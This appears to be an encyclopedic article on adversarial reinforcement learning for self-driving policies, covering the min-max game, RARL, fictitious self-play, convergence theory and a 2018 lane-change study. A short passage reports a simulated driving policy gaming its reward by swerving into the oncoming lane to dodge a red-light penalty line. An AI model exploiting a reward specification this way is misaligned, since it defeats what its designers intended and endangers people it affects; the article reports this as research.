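# Adversarial reinforcement learning for autonomous driving policies: the min-max formulation, the early single-scenario studies and what followed

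## What a driving policy learns and what an adversary adds

Adversarial reinforcement learning for self-driving cars trains two programs against each other. One program drives, and the other, called the adversary, controls something that makes driving harder, such as a neighbouring car or a small error in the steering. The adversary earns reward when the driving program does badly. This is meant to give the driving program practice in dangerous situations, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to teach it much. Research applying this method to cars began in the late 2010s and draws on game theory and robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand disturbances.

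### The driving pipeline

A self-driving car has to turn sensor readings into movements of the wheel and pedals many times a second. Engineers have traditionally split this job into stages, and Kapse (2026) lists five in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Perception picks out lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, prediction estimates where those road users will go next, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. An error in one stage can cause errors in the stages after it. In Kapse's example, perception misclassifies a traffic light, so the planner works from the wrong colour, which may cause a collision.

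End-to-end learning replaces this chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. When Shen, Wang and colleagues reviewed the security of driving systems in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2022), industry mostly built modular systems and kept end-to-end networks for demonstrations. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve now all train their networks end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, still keeps distinct components inside its network, and a separate layer checks the paths that the network proposes, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The companies disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut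 to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

A driving policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to what the car does, and it can cover more or less of the driving pipeline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the output may be a manoeuvre such as a lane change, a trajectory for a conventional controller to follow, or the steering angle and acceleration. The input may be raw camera images or a list of positions and speeds, which assumes that perception has already been done.

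### Reinforcement learning through one drive

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and one of its drives shows all the parts of reinforcement learning.

The policy drives in a simulator, a program that computes how the traffic scene changes, here in steps of a tenth of a second. The state is the full description of the scene at one moment. The policy receives only part of it: the car's own speed and size, its place in the lane, the next two waypoints on its route, the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road. The state also includes the tyres' grip, which the policy cannot observe. The policy then picks an action, here a combination of one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 metres per second squared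 and one of thirteen steering angles up to 38 degrees either way. The simulator advances the scene by one step and returns a reward.

The reward defines what the designers count as good driving. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, and each step at 2.5 metres per second or more adds up to 0.00025. Crossing a red light subtracts up to 1, and hitting another vehicle at v metres per second subtracts up to 1 + 0.1v. Sisask and colleagues vary most of these weights from one simulated driver to the next, so that the simulation includes both careful and careless drivers. In a drive of 20 seconds, or 200 steps, a car that passes four waypoints without a violation or collision receives 1.0 for the waypoints and up to 0.05 for keeping moving, leaving aside some small terms for lane position and smoothness. Under the heaviest penalty, a car that hits another at 10 metres per second loses 2, the reward for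 eight waypoints, and its drive ends.

The sum of rewards over a drive is the return. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full penalty. Because traffic varies and the policy makes some choices at random, training aims to maximise the average, or expected, return over many drives. A typical training algorithm lets the policy drive, compares each outcome with what the policy usually obtains from a similar position, and adjusts the network to make the better choices more likely. This takes a great deal of driving. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, one on 57 years of driving and the other on 630, each in eight to ten days on one graphics processor.

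The algorithm optimizes the reward as written, even where it differs from what the designers intended. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for running a red light applied only when the car crossed a line across the entering lane, and the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid that line. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this maneuver.

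All of this assumes a closed loop, in which the car's actions change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) contrasts a closed loop with replaying recorded traffic. If a vehicle cuts across three lanes and the car under test brakes, the surrounding cars in a replay carry on as recorded, even if that takes them through the braking car, whereas in a closed loop they respond. This matters for learning as well as testing, because a policy that acts for itself gets into positions that good drivers seldom occupy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained in closed loop by self-play, where the learned policy also drives the other cars, slowed down and steered back into the lane. Such recoveries are common in self-play but rare in recorded expert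 drives, and the same network drifted off the road when it was trained to imitate those drives.

### Why rare crashes barely move an average

Serious crashes are very rare. According to Waymo's safety data to June 2026, human drivers on comparable streets had 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, or about one every five million miles. Waymo's own cars had 0.01 per million miles.

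Suppose that one simulated drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, with a return of −100, and that every other drive earns 10. The mean return is (9,999 × 10 − 100) / 10,000 = 9.989. A policy that never crashed would average 10, so removing every crash raises the mean by only about 0.01. A policy that avoids all crashes by driving a little more slowly, and so earns 9.98 each time, scores worse than the one that crashes. One reason Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) give for adding an adversary, in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, is that the expected reward can stay high even when failures carry a large penalty.

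Making the crash penalty even larger strengthens the training signal but also makes it much noisier. If a crash returns −10,000, the mean return drops to about 9, so eliminating crashes would raise it by about one point. But the algorithm has to estimate that mean from a batch of drives. With 400 drives per batch, about 96% of batches contain no crash and average exactly 10, while a batch with one crash averages about −15.

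Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, state the problem in general form. At each update the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, by averaging contributions from many samples. Let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical, and suppose that the contributions from ordinary driving cancel out on average. Setting those ordinary contributions to zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged but removes their noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance then falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million if one sample in a million is critical. The proof also assumes that the squared size of a contribution is independent of whether the sample is critical. They defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still close to random, so the factor of a million is better taken as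 an indication of how severe the problem can be than as a constant.

They also warn that crashes alone make poor training material, and this applies directly to adversaries. The critical set has to include near-misses too, because a policy that meets only crashes receives penalties without ever learning which response would have earned a higher reward.

An adversary is designed to raise ρ by pushing the simulation towards critical moments, so a batch of 400 drives may contain dozens of them. However, the average then covers a mix of traffic that no real road produces, and a policy that does well on that mix may be needlessly cautious on an ordinary street.

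### Attacks on perception and pressure on decisions

Most people who have heard of adversarial attacks on self-driving cars will think of the doctored stop sign, which is an attack on perception because it changes what a camera or lidar network detects. The attacks that Shen and colleagues review use stickers on signs or lasers aimed at sensors to make the network miss a real object or detect one that is not there. The components that rely on the network's output may then work as intended, but with false information about the road.

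Such an attack can fool the network without changing how the car drives. The missed object may be too far away to matter yet, or the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next may keep following it through the frames where the network misses it. Shen and colleagues ran stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the network alone often contradicted results for the whole driving system.

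An adversary that targets decisions makes the driving problem itself harder without attacking the perception network. It can make another car cut in, so that the policy receives the car's position and speed correctly but must decide whether to brake, swerve or hold course. It can disturb the controls. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the adversary could add up to 20% of the maximum steering command, which is 4 degrees on a car whose policy may steer up to 20 degrees. It can also falsify the state estimate, so that the policy receives a gap of 20 metres to the car behind when the true gap is 12 metres.

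The falsified estimate is a borderline case, since a real attacker would probably have to deceive a sensor to produce it. It belongs here because the experimenter changes the numbers directly and studies the resulting decision, with no camera or lidar network involved. Perception failures and decision failures need different remedies. A sign detector that withstands stickers won't help a car that brakes too late when someone cuts in, and training against aggressive drivers won't help the car detect a stop sign that its camera has missed.

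### Finding failures and training against them

An adversary can be used to test a policy or to change it. In adversarial testing, the policy stays fixed while the adversary searches for situations where the policy fails. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) therefore classifies the scenarios these searches produce under evaluation, separately from methods for learning to drive.

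The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). It used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars, which behave naturally most of the time and make a hostile move only at selected moments. In 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 1.58 of every ten million drives in natural traffic and 3.21 of every thousand in adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times as often. To recover the natural crash rate, Feng and colleagues weighted each crash by how likely its sequence of events was in natural traffic relative to adversarial traffic. Estimating the rate to a given precision then took about 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million. The testing did not improve the car's driving, and Feng and colleagues left training on these events to future work.

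Adversarial training closes that gap by using the failures to improve the policy. The adversary finds a weakness in the current policy, the policy updates on the resulting drives, and the adversary searches again. A scenario that is useful for testing may be useless for training, and vice versa. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, observe that a stress test may call for extreme events, whereas training needs events that are hard but realistic.

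A policy learns almost nothing from a collision it cannot avoid. If a car pulls out five metres ahead of a policy travelling at 20 metres per second, no braking or steering will prevent the crash. Every action leads to roughly the same penalty, so the algorithm has no grounds for preferring one over another. A penalty that grows with impact speed, like the one in the Tartu simulator, would preserve part of the training signal, because braking still reduces that speed. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that training on such unsolvable scenarios makes the policy overly conservative, so they require that at least one possible policy could get through each scenario safely. An unsolvable scenario still has some value to a tester as a record of where the physical limits lie.

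### The designer's choices

Anyone who sets up adversarial training has to settle six matters, roughly in this order. The first is who the players are and whether their interests are exactly opposed, as in the usual min-max formulation, where the policy maximises the return that the adversary tries to minimise. The second is whether the adversary controls other cars, the steering and pedals, or the policy's inputs, and within what limits. The third is the adversary's reward, which needs as much care as the policy's because the adversary will exploit a loose specification just as readily. Nie and colleagues report that some methods which search aggressively for collisions produce vehicles that spin in place or make physically impossible turns to hit their target.

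The training schedule sets when each side learns and for how long. A policy that faces a fully trained adversary from the start may only crash, while an adversary that stops learning soon becomes easy to beat. The designer then chooses the range of scenarios, from a single lane change on an empty road to thousands of recorded traffic scenes. This range limits how far any success is likely to carry over. The last choice is how to test the policy. Good results against the training adversary may show only that the policy has learned how that adversary behaves, so a convincing test runs in closed loop, uses an adversary the policy has never met, and also measures how the car drives without one.

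## Writing the min-max problem and training both players

### The game and its objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that nothing except the driving policy learns. The simulated traffic may behave randomly, but it follows the same rules throughout training. A second learner breaks this assumption, because the best way to drive now depends on what the adversary has learned so far. The usual model for this situation is the Markov game, in which two or more players act at each step and the next state depends on the current state and on all their actions. With two players whose interests are exactly opposed, seven items define the game:

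(S, A, B, P, r, γ, s₀)

Suppose the policy drives on a motorway and the adversary drives the car in the next lane. S is the set of possible states, here the positions, speeds and headings of both cars. A is the set of accelerations and steering angles available to the policy, and B is the same for the adversary. P gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. In a simulator, it is determined by the physics of the two cars and any random traffic around them. The function r(s, a, b) is the policy's reward for one step, and the adversary receives −r. γ is the discount factor, and s₀ is the starting situation. The adversary can also act on the policy's own car instead of driving another. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, B is the set of small errors that the adversary adds to the car's steering and acceleration.

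Write π for the driving policy, μ for the adversary and J(π, μ) for the expected discounted return when the two meet. Training looks for

max over π of ( min over μ of J(π, μ) ).

The inner minimization finds, for each possible policy, the adversary that lowers its return the most. The outer maximization then selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. The order matters because the policy is fixed before the adversary responds, much as a company finishes a car before it goes on the road. Strictly, this is a max-min problem. Control engineers minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which swaps the two operations, and the name "min-max" has stuck even when the problem is written with rewards, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*.

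### Hold speed or leave a gap

A one-step game with two choices per side shows how far this objective can differ from the average. The policy either holds its speed or leaves a gap, and the car alongside either yields or cuts in.

| | Other car yields | Other car cuts in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Leave a gap | 6 | 4 | 4 |

If other cars cut in 5% of the time, holding speed earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.0 on average and leaving a gap earns 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9, so a policy trained on the average holds its speed. The max-min policy leaves the gap whatever the cut-in rate, because the worst reward is 4 for leaving a gap and −50 for holding speed. With a cut-in rate of p, holding speed earns 10 − 60p on average and leaving a gap earns 6 − 2p. These are equal at p = 4/58, or about 6.9%, and above that rate both policies leave the gap.

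At the 5% rate, the cautious choice scores 1.1 points less per encounter on average. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much one trusts the 5% figure and whether −50 reflects how bad a crash is.

Reversing the order doesn't change the value of this game. If the adversary committed first, the policy could earn 10 against yielding but only 4 against cutting in, so the adversary would cut in and the value would still be 4. The policy's choice to leave a gap and the adversary's choice to cut in form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

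### From robust control to RARL

Designing against the worst case is an old habit in control engineering. A controller built on a mathematical model will run on a machine that differs from the model, and H-infinity control, a central method of robust control, treats the difference as a disturbance w that pushes the system around. The designer tries to keep the resulting error z small in relation to w. Morimoto and Doya carried this into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 that became a journal article in 2005. They write the control problem as a game over

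V = ∫ (zᵀz − g² wᵀw) dt

in which the controller makes V small and a "disturber" makes it large. (Their symbol for g is γ, which here already stands for the discount.) The second term charges the disturber for its effort at a price of g². If the price is too low, no adequate controller exists.

They tested the method on swinging up a pendulum. Both their robust controller and an ordinarily trained one learned the task with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the robust controller still succeeded. However, it needed more swings than the ordinary controller on the original pendulum, a small loss of performance due to caution, as in the cut-in game.

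Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced Markov games to machine learning and adopted the rule "maximize your reward in the worst case" from game theory. The paper's algorithm, minimax-Q, learns a value for every combination of state, agent's action and opponent's action, and then solves a small max-min problem in each state.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid and compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that ignores the opponent's choices. Two policies trained by Q-learning won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent, and one of them also won 76% against a hand-written opponent. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. Neither Q-learning policy won a single game against its challenger, a weakness that the earlier results had not revealed.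 The two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers. They should have won about half if training had fully converged, so a million training steps had not been enough.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) combine the two lines of work in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the method its usual name, RARL. They represent both players with deep neural networks. Like control engineers, they treat a difference between simulator and reality as an extra force. More friction than expected, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. Listing every possible difference is impractical, so they train an adversary to find the forces that do the most damage.

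Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, using simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots and a pole balanced on a cart. For the best policy on each task, RARL raised the undisturbed return from 5,093 to 5,444 on a running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a two-legged walker. On the other three tasks, the results were equal or very slightly lower. RARL helped more consistently when they changed the robots' mass or friction after training, as its policies then lost less of their return than ordinary ones. A policy can therefore gain some robustness to conditions that its adversary only imitated, at least when those conditions act like forces.

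### Alternating training, step by step

RARL does not solve the max-min problem directly. It trains the two players in turns:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of drives, and record the state, both actions and both rewards at every step.
3. Discard the adversary's actions and rewards, and update the policy on the rest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of updates.
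4. Freeze the policy and train the adversary in the same way, on its own actions and the negated rewards.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until neither side improves or the computing budget runs out.

Freezing one side makes this practical. If both sides learned at once, each would face an environment that kept changing as the other learned. A frozen adversary is just another part of the simulator, so the policy again faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and any standard algorithm will do. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can change in one update. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still follows the same steps, with a newer algorithm.

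In the cut-in game, alternating training settles after one round. If the policy starts by holding speed, the adversary learns to cut in, and the policy then learns to leave a gap. The adversary keeps cutting in because that limits the policy's payoff to 4, while yielding would raise it to 6.

Li, Wu and colleagues use less computation by not training a separate opponent. They train each learner as if all the other players acted in the worst possible way for it, and they approximate that worst case with a single calculation. This takes the action another car would normally choose and shifts it a small distance in the direction that most reduces the learner's estimated return. If the shift is too small, the policy trains against almost ordinary behaviour, but if it is too large, the estimate no longer holds at the shifted action and learning may fail.

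### When alternation goes round in circles

Alternation settled in the cut-in game because one pair of fixed choices was stable. Other games, such as matching pennies, have no such pair. In a driving version of matching pennies, two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each must pick the north or the south edge at the same moment. The policy earns 1 if they pick different edges and pass safely, and −1 if they pick the same edge and crash.

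If the policy starts on the north edge, the adversary learns to go north, the policy moves south, the adversary follows, and the policy returns north. After two updates each, the cycle repeats. More training does not help, because the latest policy always picks one edge and the next adversary learns to hit it every time. The solution is to choose each edge with probability one half, which gives an expected reward of 0 against any adversary, whereas no fixed choice guarantees more than −1.

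Real drivers can usually see each other and keep to an agreed side, so the pure form of this game is rare. Milder versions occur, for example when two cars reach a merge together and each must accelerate or brake before knowing what the other will do. Littman attributes the need for randomness to this uncertainty about the opponent's current move. In games where players take turns and see each other's moves, some fixed strategy is always as good as the best random one.

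*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which comes mainly from an automotive laboratory at Tsinghua University, places RARL in a family of methods that can cycle like this and never reach an equilibrium. Another family evaluates each policy against its exact worst-case opponent before improving it. This provably converges, but it requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for the adversary in every round. Ren and colleagues instead replace the exact maximum over the adversary's actions with a smooth weighted average that gives the most damaging actions the most weight. They prove that the basic algorithm converges, but support its extension to neural networks only with experiments.

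Another remedy is to respond to the opponent's whole history. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of the other's past behaviour. In the narrow-road example, suppose the policy chooses first in each round, and each side repeats its last choice whenever the other's past choices are evenly split. If the policy starts north, north makes up 20% of its choices after five rounds, 60% after ten and 45% after twenty. An opponent that always picked the policy's more common edge would cause a crash in 80%, then 60%, then 55% of encounters, approaching the unavoidable 50%.

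Only the average policy improves, while the individual choices keep swinging from one edge to the other and stay at each edge for longer each time. The latest policy is therefore as easy to hit as it was under plain alternation. Anyone who trains this way has to keep the average policy and drive with it.

### Fictitious self-play with two networks

In a game with two choices, a player's average strategy can be computed from two counts. A driving policy is a network with many thousands of weights, and averaging the weights of old networks does not generally average their behaviour. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, address this with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which gives each player two networks.

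Each player has two networks. One learns a best response to the opponents by reinforcement learning, using a buffer of recent experience that overwrites its oldest entries. The other learns the player's average behaviour by imitating the best responses the player has used over its whole history, using a reservoir buffer of those actions.

The reservoir keeps a uniform random sample of all the examples it has received. Once a buffer of size k is full, the nth example enters with probability k/n and replaces a random old one. In the driving version by Ma and colleagues, the buffers hold 20,000 examples, so the 200,000th example has a 10% chance of getting in. On the narrow road, a buffer that kept only the latest examples might hold nothing but one long run of "north", and the average network would learn to go north every time. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with such a sliding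 window, training diverged.

During play, each player mostly follows its average network so that its opponents can learn to respond to it. If it always did so, it would produce no new best-response actions to learn from, so Heinrich and Silver have each player use its best-response network in 10% of games. Progress stalled when players used it in 50% of games.

Their tests used poker, where a player who never varies is easy to beat. They measured exploitability, the average amount that the best possible opponents win against the learned strategies. In a small game with six cards, NFSP reduced exploitability to near zero, whereas a standard deep reinforcement learning method remained highly exploitable. In full-size limit Texas Hold'em, NFSP lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, compared with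 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

Ma and colleagues combine the method with alternating training. The policy's best-response network trains against the adversary's average network, its actions go into the reservoir, and the policy's average network is refitted to the reservoir. The adversary then does the same against the policy's new average network.

This adaptation has a weakness that the poker version does not. In poker, folding, calling and raising are separate options, and a network can give each its own probability. Ma and colleagues instead represent the average over steering and acceleration with a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If half the stored examples steer ten degrees left around an obstacle and half steer ten degrees right, the best-fitting Gaussian centres on straight ahead, an action that no best response ever chose and that may drive the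 car into the obstacle.

### What theory guarantees

The most firmly established results are for games with finitely many states and actions. Every discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game of this kind has an optimal policy, which may have to be random, and its max-min and min-max values are equal. Littman's paper describes an iterative method that converges to the correct values when the rules of the game are known. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play also converges in finite two-player zero-sum games.

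Driving falls outside these conditions mainly because positions and speeds vary continuously. The policy in the Tartu simulator had only 91 possible actions. Against an adversary with the same choices, each state would need a table of 91 × 91 = 8,281 outcomes. A computer can solve one such table quickly, but continuous states would require infinitely many of them.

Continuous states are manageable in one special case, the linear-quadratic game, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state x, the control u and the disturbance w, and the cost is quadratic in all three. Gradient methods can in general stop at any stationary point, where small changes to the policies bring no further progress. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved that every stationary point of these games is a Nash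 equilibrium, and that methods that solve the adversary's problem inside each policy update converge to it.

RARL's plain alternation is less reliable, even here. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single state variable, which can stand for a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The policy sets u = −Kx and the adversary sets w = −Lx. With the numbers in their example, each step multiplies the deviation by

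2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

A policy that is stable without an adversary is not necessarily a safe starting point for training. Without any control, the deviation grows 2.7-fold per step. A starting policy of K = −4.6 with no adversary reduces this factor to 0.63, so the car returns to the centre. If we then freeze this policy and train the adversary, L rises without limit. Once L passes about 2.5, the factor exceeds 1 and the car leaves the road.

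A better starting policy is not enough by itself. With K = −6.6, the policy can withstand even the worst disturbance, and the adversary's training settles at a best response. But when Zhang, Hu and Başar froze that adversary and went on training the policy, the system became unstable again. As in H-infinity control, the cost function penalizes the adversary for its disturbances, and a frozen adversary's disturbances grow with the car's deviation. The policy could therefore improve its own score by letting the car swing further and further out, which increased the adversary's penalty, whereas an adversary that was still learning would have changed its disturbances to avoid that penalty.

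Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that training converges if it starts from a policy that withstands the worst disturbance and if the adversary is fully retrained after every small policy update. They also show how to repair a weaker starting policy. After the repair, simply alternating one update per side also converged in the first example. Morimoto and Doya had earlier started their linear experiment from a controller designed to be stable, and Ma and colleagues begin RARL with a policy that has already learned to drive without disturbances. Starting this way is sensible, but nobody has proved that it suffices for a car, since Zhang, Hu and Başar leave nonlinear systems to future work.

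The theory also depends on the game being zero-sum. Zhang, Hu and Başar point to negative results for linear-quadratic games in which the two sides' rewards do not sum to zero. Even this limited theory therefore does not cover a game in which the adversary is rewarded only for collisions while the policy is also rewarded for speed and comfort.

For deep neural networks, there is no general guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. The expected return is neither convex nor concave in the networks' weights, and finding an equilibrium can then be "prohibitive", according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). Existing proofs rely on conditions that real networks may not meet. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes smoothness and strong convexity, which it acknowledges may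 not strictly hold for deep networks. Even then, it proves convergence only to a stationary point, which outside special cases need not be an equilibrium. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence for an idealised driving game in which each optimisation step is exact. A RARL run that has stopped improving may therefore have reached an equilibrium or a poor stationary point, or it may be partway through a slow cycle. The training curve alone will not distinguish these cases, but they can be distinguished with Littman's test, which freezes the policy and trains a new challenger against it.

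### The allowed adversaries define robustness

Even an exact solution is robust only to the adversaries in the set over which the minimum is taken. In the cut-in game, changing this set can change the max-min policy even when the rewards and algorithm stay the same. Suppose the other car may choose how often to cut in, up to a limit set by the designer. With a limit of 5%, the worst-case values are 7.0 for holding speed and 5.9 for leaving a gap, so the policy holds its speed. With a limit of 10%, they are 4.0 and 5.8, so it leaves the gap.

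Pinto and colleagues use the adversary's maximum force as this kind of parameter. At zero force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. More force concentrates training on a smaller and worse share of possible drives, and too much makes learning unstable or the task impossible. The difficulty is greatest for systems that are already hard to stabilise. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for these systems, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and an overly strong one can reduce the robustness of the final policy.

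Adversary sets differ in the kinds of disturbance they include as well as in size. Adversaries in this literature push on the simulated body, add noise to the policy's actions, take over the controls at intervals, alter the physics or falsify observations. An excellent worst-case return against steering errors doesn't guarantee that a policy can handle cut-ins if it was never trained against them.

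Besides being poor training material, unavoidable crashes break the objective if the set allows them. Suppose the other car in the cut-in game had a third option, a sideswipe that gave the policy a payoff of −50 whatever it did. Both rows of the table would then have a worst case of −50, and the max-min rule would rank a careful policy and a reckless one equally. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure. In its example, the adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed, and every policy loses traction.

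In their cruise-control example, the adversary chooses the car's maximum braking rate and its closing speed on the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle keeps a steady speed, a car closing at v metres per second with a maximum braking rate of a needs v²/(2a) metres to avoid hitting it. With a 20-metre gap and good grip (a = 8), the car can avoid a collision at closing speeds up to about 18 metres per second. On ice (a = 2), the limit is about 9. The largest useful set of adversaries contains only and all the combinations of braking rate and closing speed within this limit.

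No such formula exists for realistic traffic, and *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier robust methods assume the designer has chosen the set well. So and colleagues estimate the boundary during training. Their classifier gives more weight to successes than to crashes, because a success shows that a condition is survivable, while a crash may only mean that the current policy is still poor. On simulated control tasks, their policies stayed safe over a range of difficult conditions more than 50% larger than the best earlier method achieved.

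## Disturbing the car's own controls: the lane-change study of 2018

An adversary can endanger a car even on an empty road by adding small errors to its steering and acceleration. Ma and colleagues at Stanford University presented a study of such an adversary at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2018 and posted it online the following year. They trained one policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and four against adversaries, using RARL and fictitious self-play, each with two different rewards for the adversary. Three of those four did worse overall than the ordinary policy in both safety and efficiency. The fourth, which combined fictitious self-play with a reward for mild disturbances, was safer but slightly less efficient.

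### An empty road and a five-centimetre target

The simulated car drives on a straight three-lane road of unlimited length, with no other vehicles. It starts in the centre lane at 10 metres per second, and the simulator picks a target lane at random, so the car must either stay in its lane or move over by one. A drive lasts at most 10 seconds, or 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. The policy receives the car's position, speed and heading, and sets an acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared and a steering angle of up to 20 degrees either way.

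Five terms make up the reward for each step:

| Term | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | rises from −1 to 1 with speed |
| Heading | 0.5 | −1 if the car points more than 45 degrees away from the road, otherwise 0 |
| Acceleration | 0.1 | from 0 down to −1 at full acceleration or braking |
| Steering | 0.2 | from 0 down to −1 at full steering |
| Lane position | 1.0 | 3 within 5 cm of the target lane's centre line, otherwise 1 minus the offset divided by the 3-metre lane width |

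A car that leaves the road receives −5 and its drive ends. This is the only kind of collision in the study.

Most of the reward comes from lane position. A fast car on the centre line earns up to 3.5 per step, or 700 over a full drive. If the same car drives 6 cm off centre, too little for a passenger to notice, its lane-position term drops from 3 to 0.98 and its total for the drive falls to just under 300. Ma and colleagues measure efficiency by the total reward without the collision penalty, so a policy that looks much less efficient on this measure may be driving just as fast, a few centimetres off centre.

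### What a 4-degree error can do

The adversary can disturb each command by up to 20% of its maximum, which is 0.6 metres per second squared of acceleration and 4 degrees of steering. The acceleration error is less dangerous than the steering error. If the policy did not correct for it during a whole drive, the car would end up 6 metres per second faster or slower than intended but still in its lane.

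A steering error acts much sooner. When the front wheels point δ degrees to one side, a car with speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) turns at a rate of about v tan(δ)/L. With v = 10 metres per second, L = 3 metres and δ = 4 degrees, this is 0.23 radians, or about 13 degrees, per second. After t seconds the car has moved sideways by roughly

½ × 10 × 0.23 × t² ≈ 1.17t² metres.

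The car's sideways displacement reaches 1.5 metres, half the width of a lane, after about 1.1 seconds. If the car began in the middle of an outer lane, its centre would then be at the edge of the road.

The policy has enough steering to prevent this, since it can turn the wheels five times as far as the adversary can. It never observes the error, only the effect on the car's heading and position. But it receives a new observation every 0.05 seconds, and in that time a 4-degree error turns the car by less than 0.7 degrees. Steering 4 degrees the other way to cancel a constant error reduces the reward by only 0.04 per step. A competent policy should therefore survive almost anything this adversary does, which makes the limit sensible for training. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) restrains a lane-keeping adversary differently, by blending its command with the policy's in a fixed proportion.

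### How zero-sum training failed

With a zero-sum reward, the adversary gains nothing by holding back. Ma and colleagues found that the largest permitted disturbance was almost always its best choice, and they saw training go wrong in three ways. They did not measure the three separately, so it is unclear how often each occurred or how much damage it did.

Some policies performed poorly because they became too cautious. A policy can be cautious on this road by slowing down. At 5 metres per second instead of 10, the same steering error takes about 2.3 seconds rather than 1.1 to move the car half a lane sideways, and the speed term is a small part of the reward. Slowing down therefore makes sense if full-strength disturbances are constant, but it is a poor choice on a road where they are rare.

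Training could also collapse early, even though Ma and colleagues first gave the policy ordinary training. A policy that had not yet learned to recover kept failing and settled into a way of driving that earned little reward but that small changes did not improve.

In other cases the policy overfitted, because an adversary that always pushes as hard as it can is predictable. If, in an extreme case, the adversary always steers 4 degrees to the left, the policy can learn to always steer 4 degrees to the right. This cancels the disturbance during training, but once the adversary is removed, the car steers 4 degrees too far to the right. Real adversaries can switch sides, so the effect will usually be milder, but the policy still learns about one size of disturbance and little about the others.

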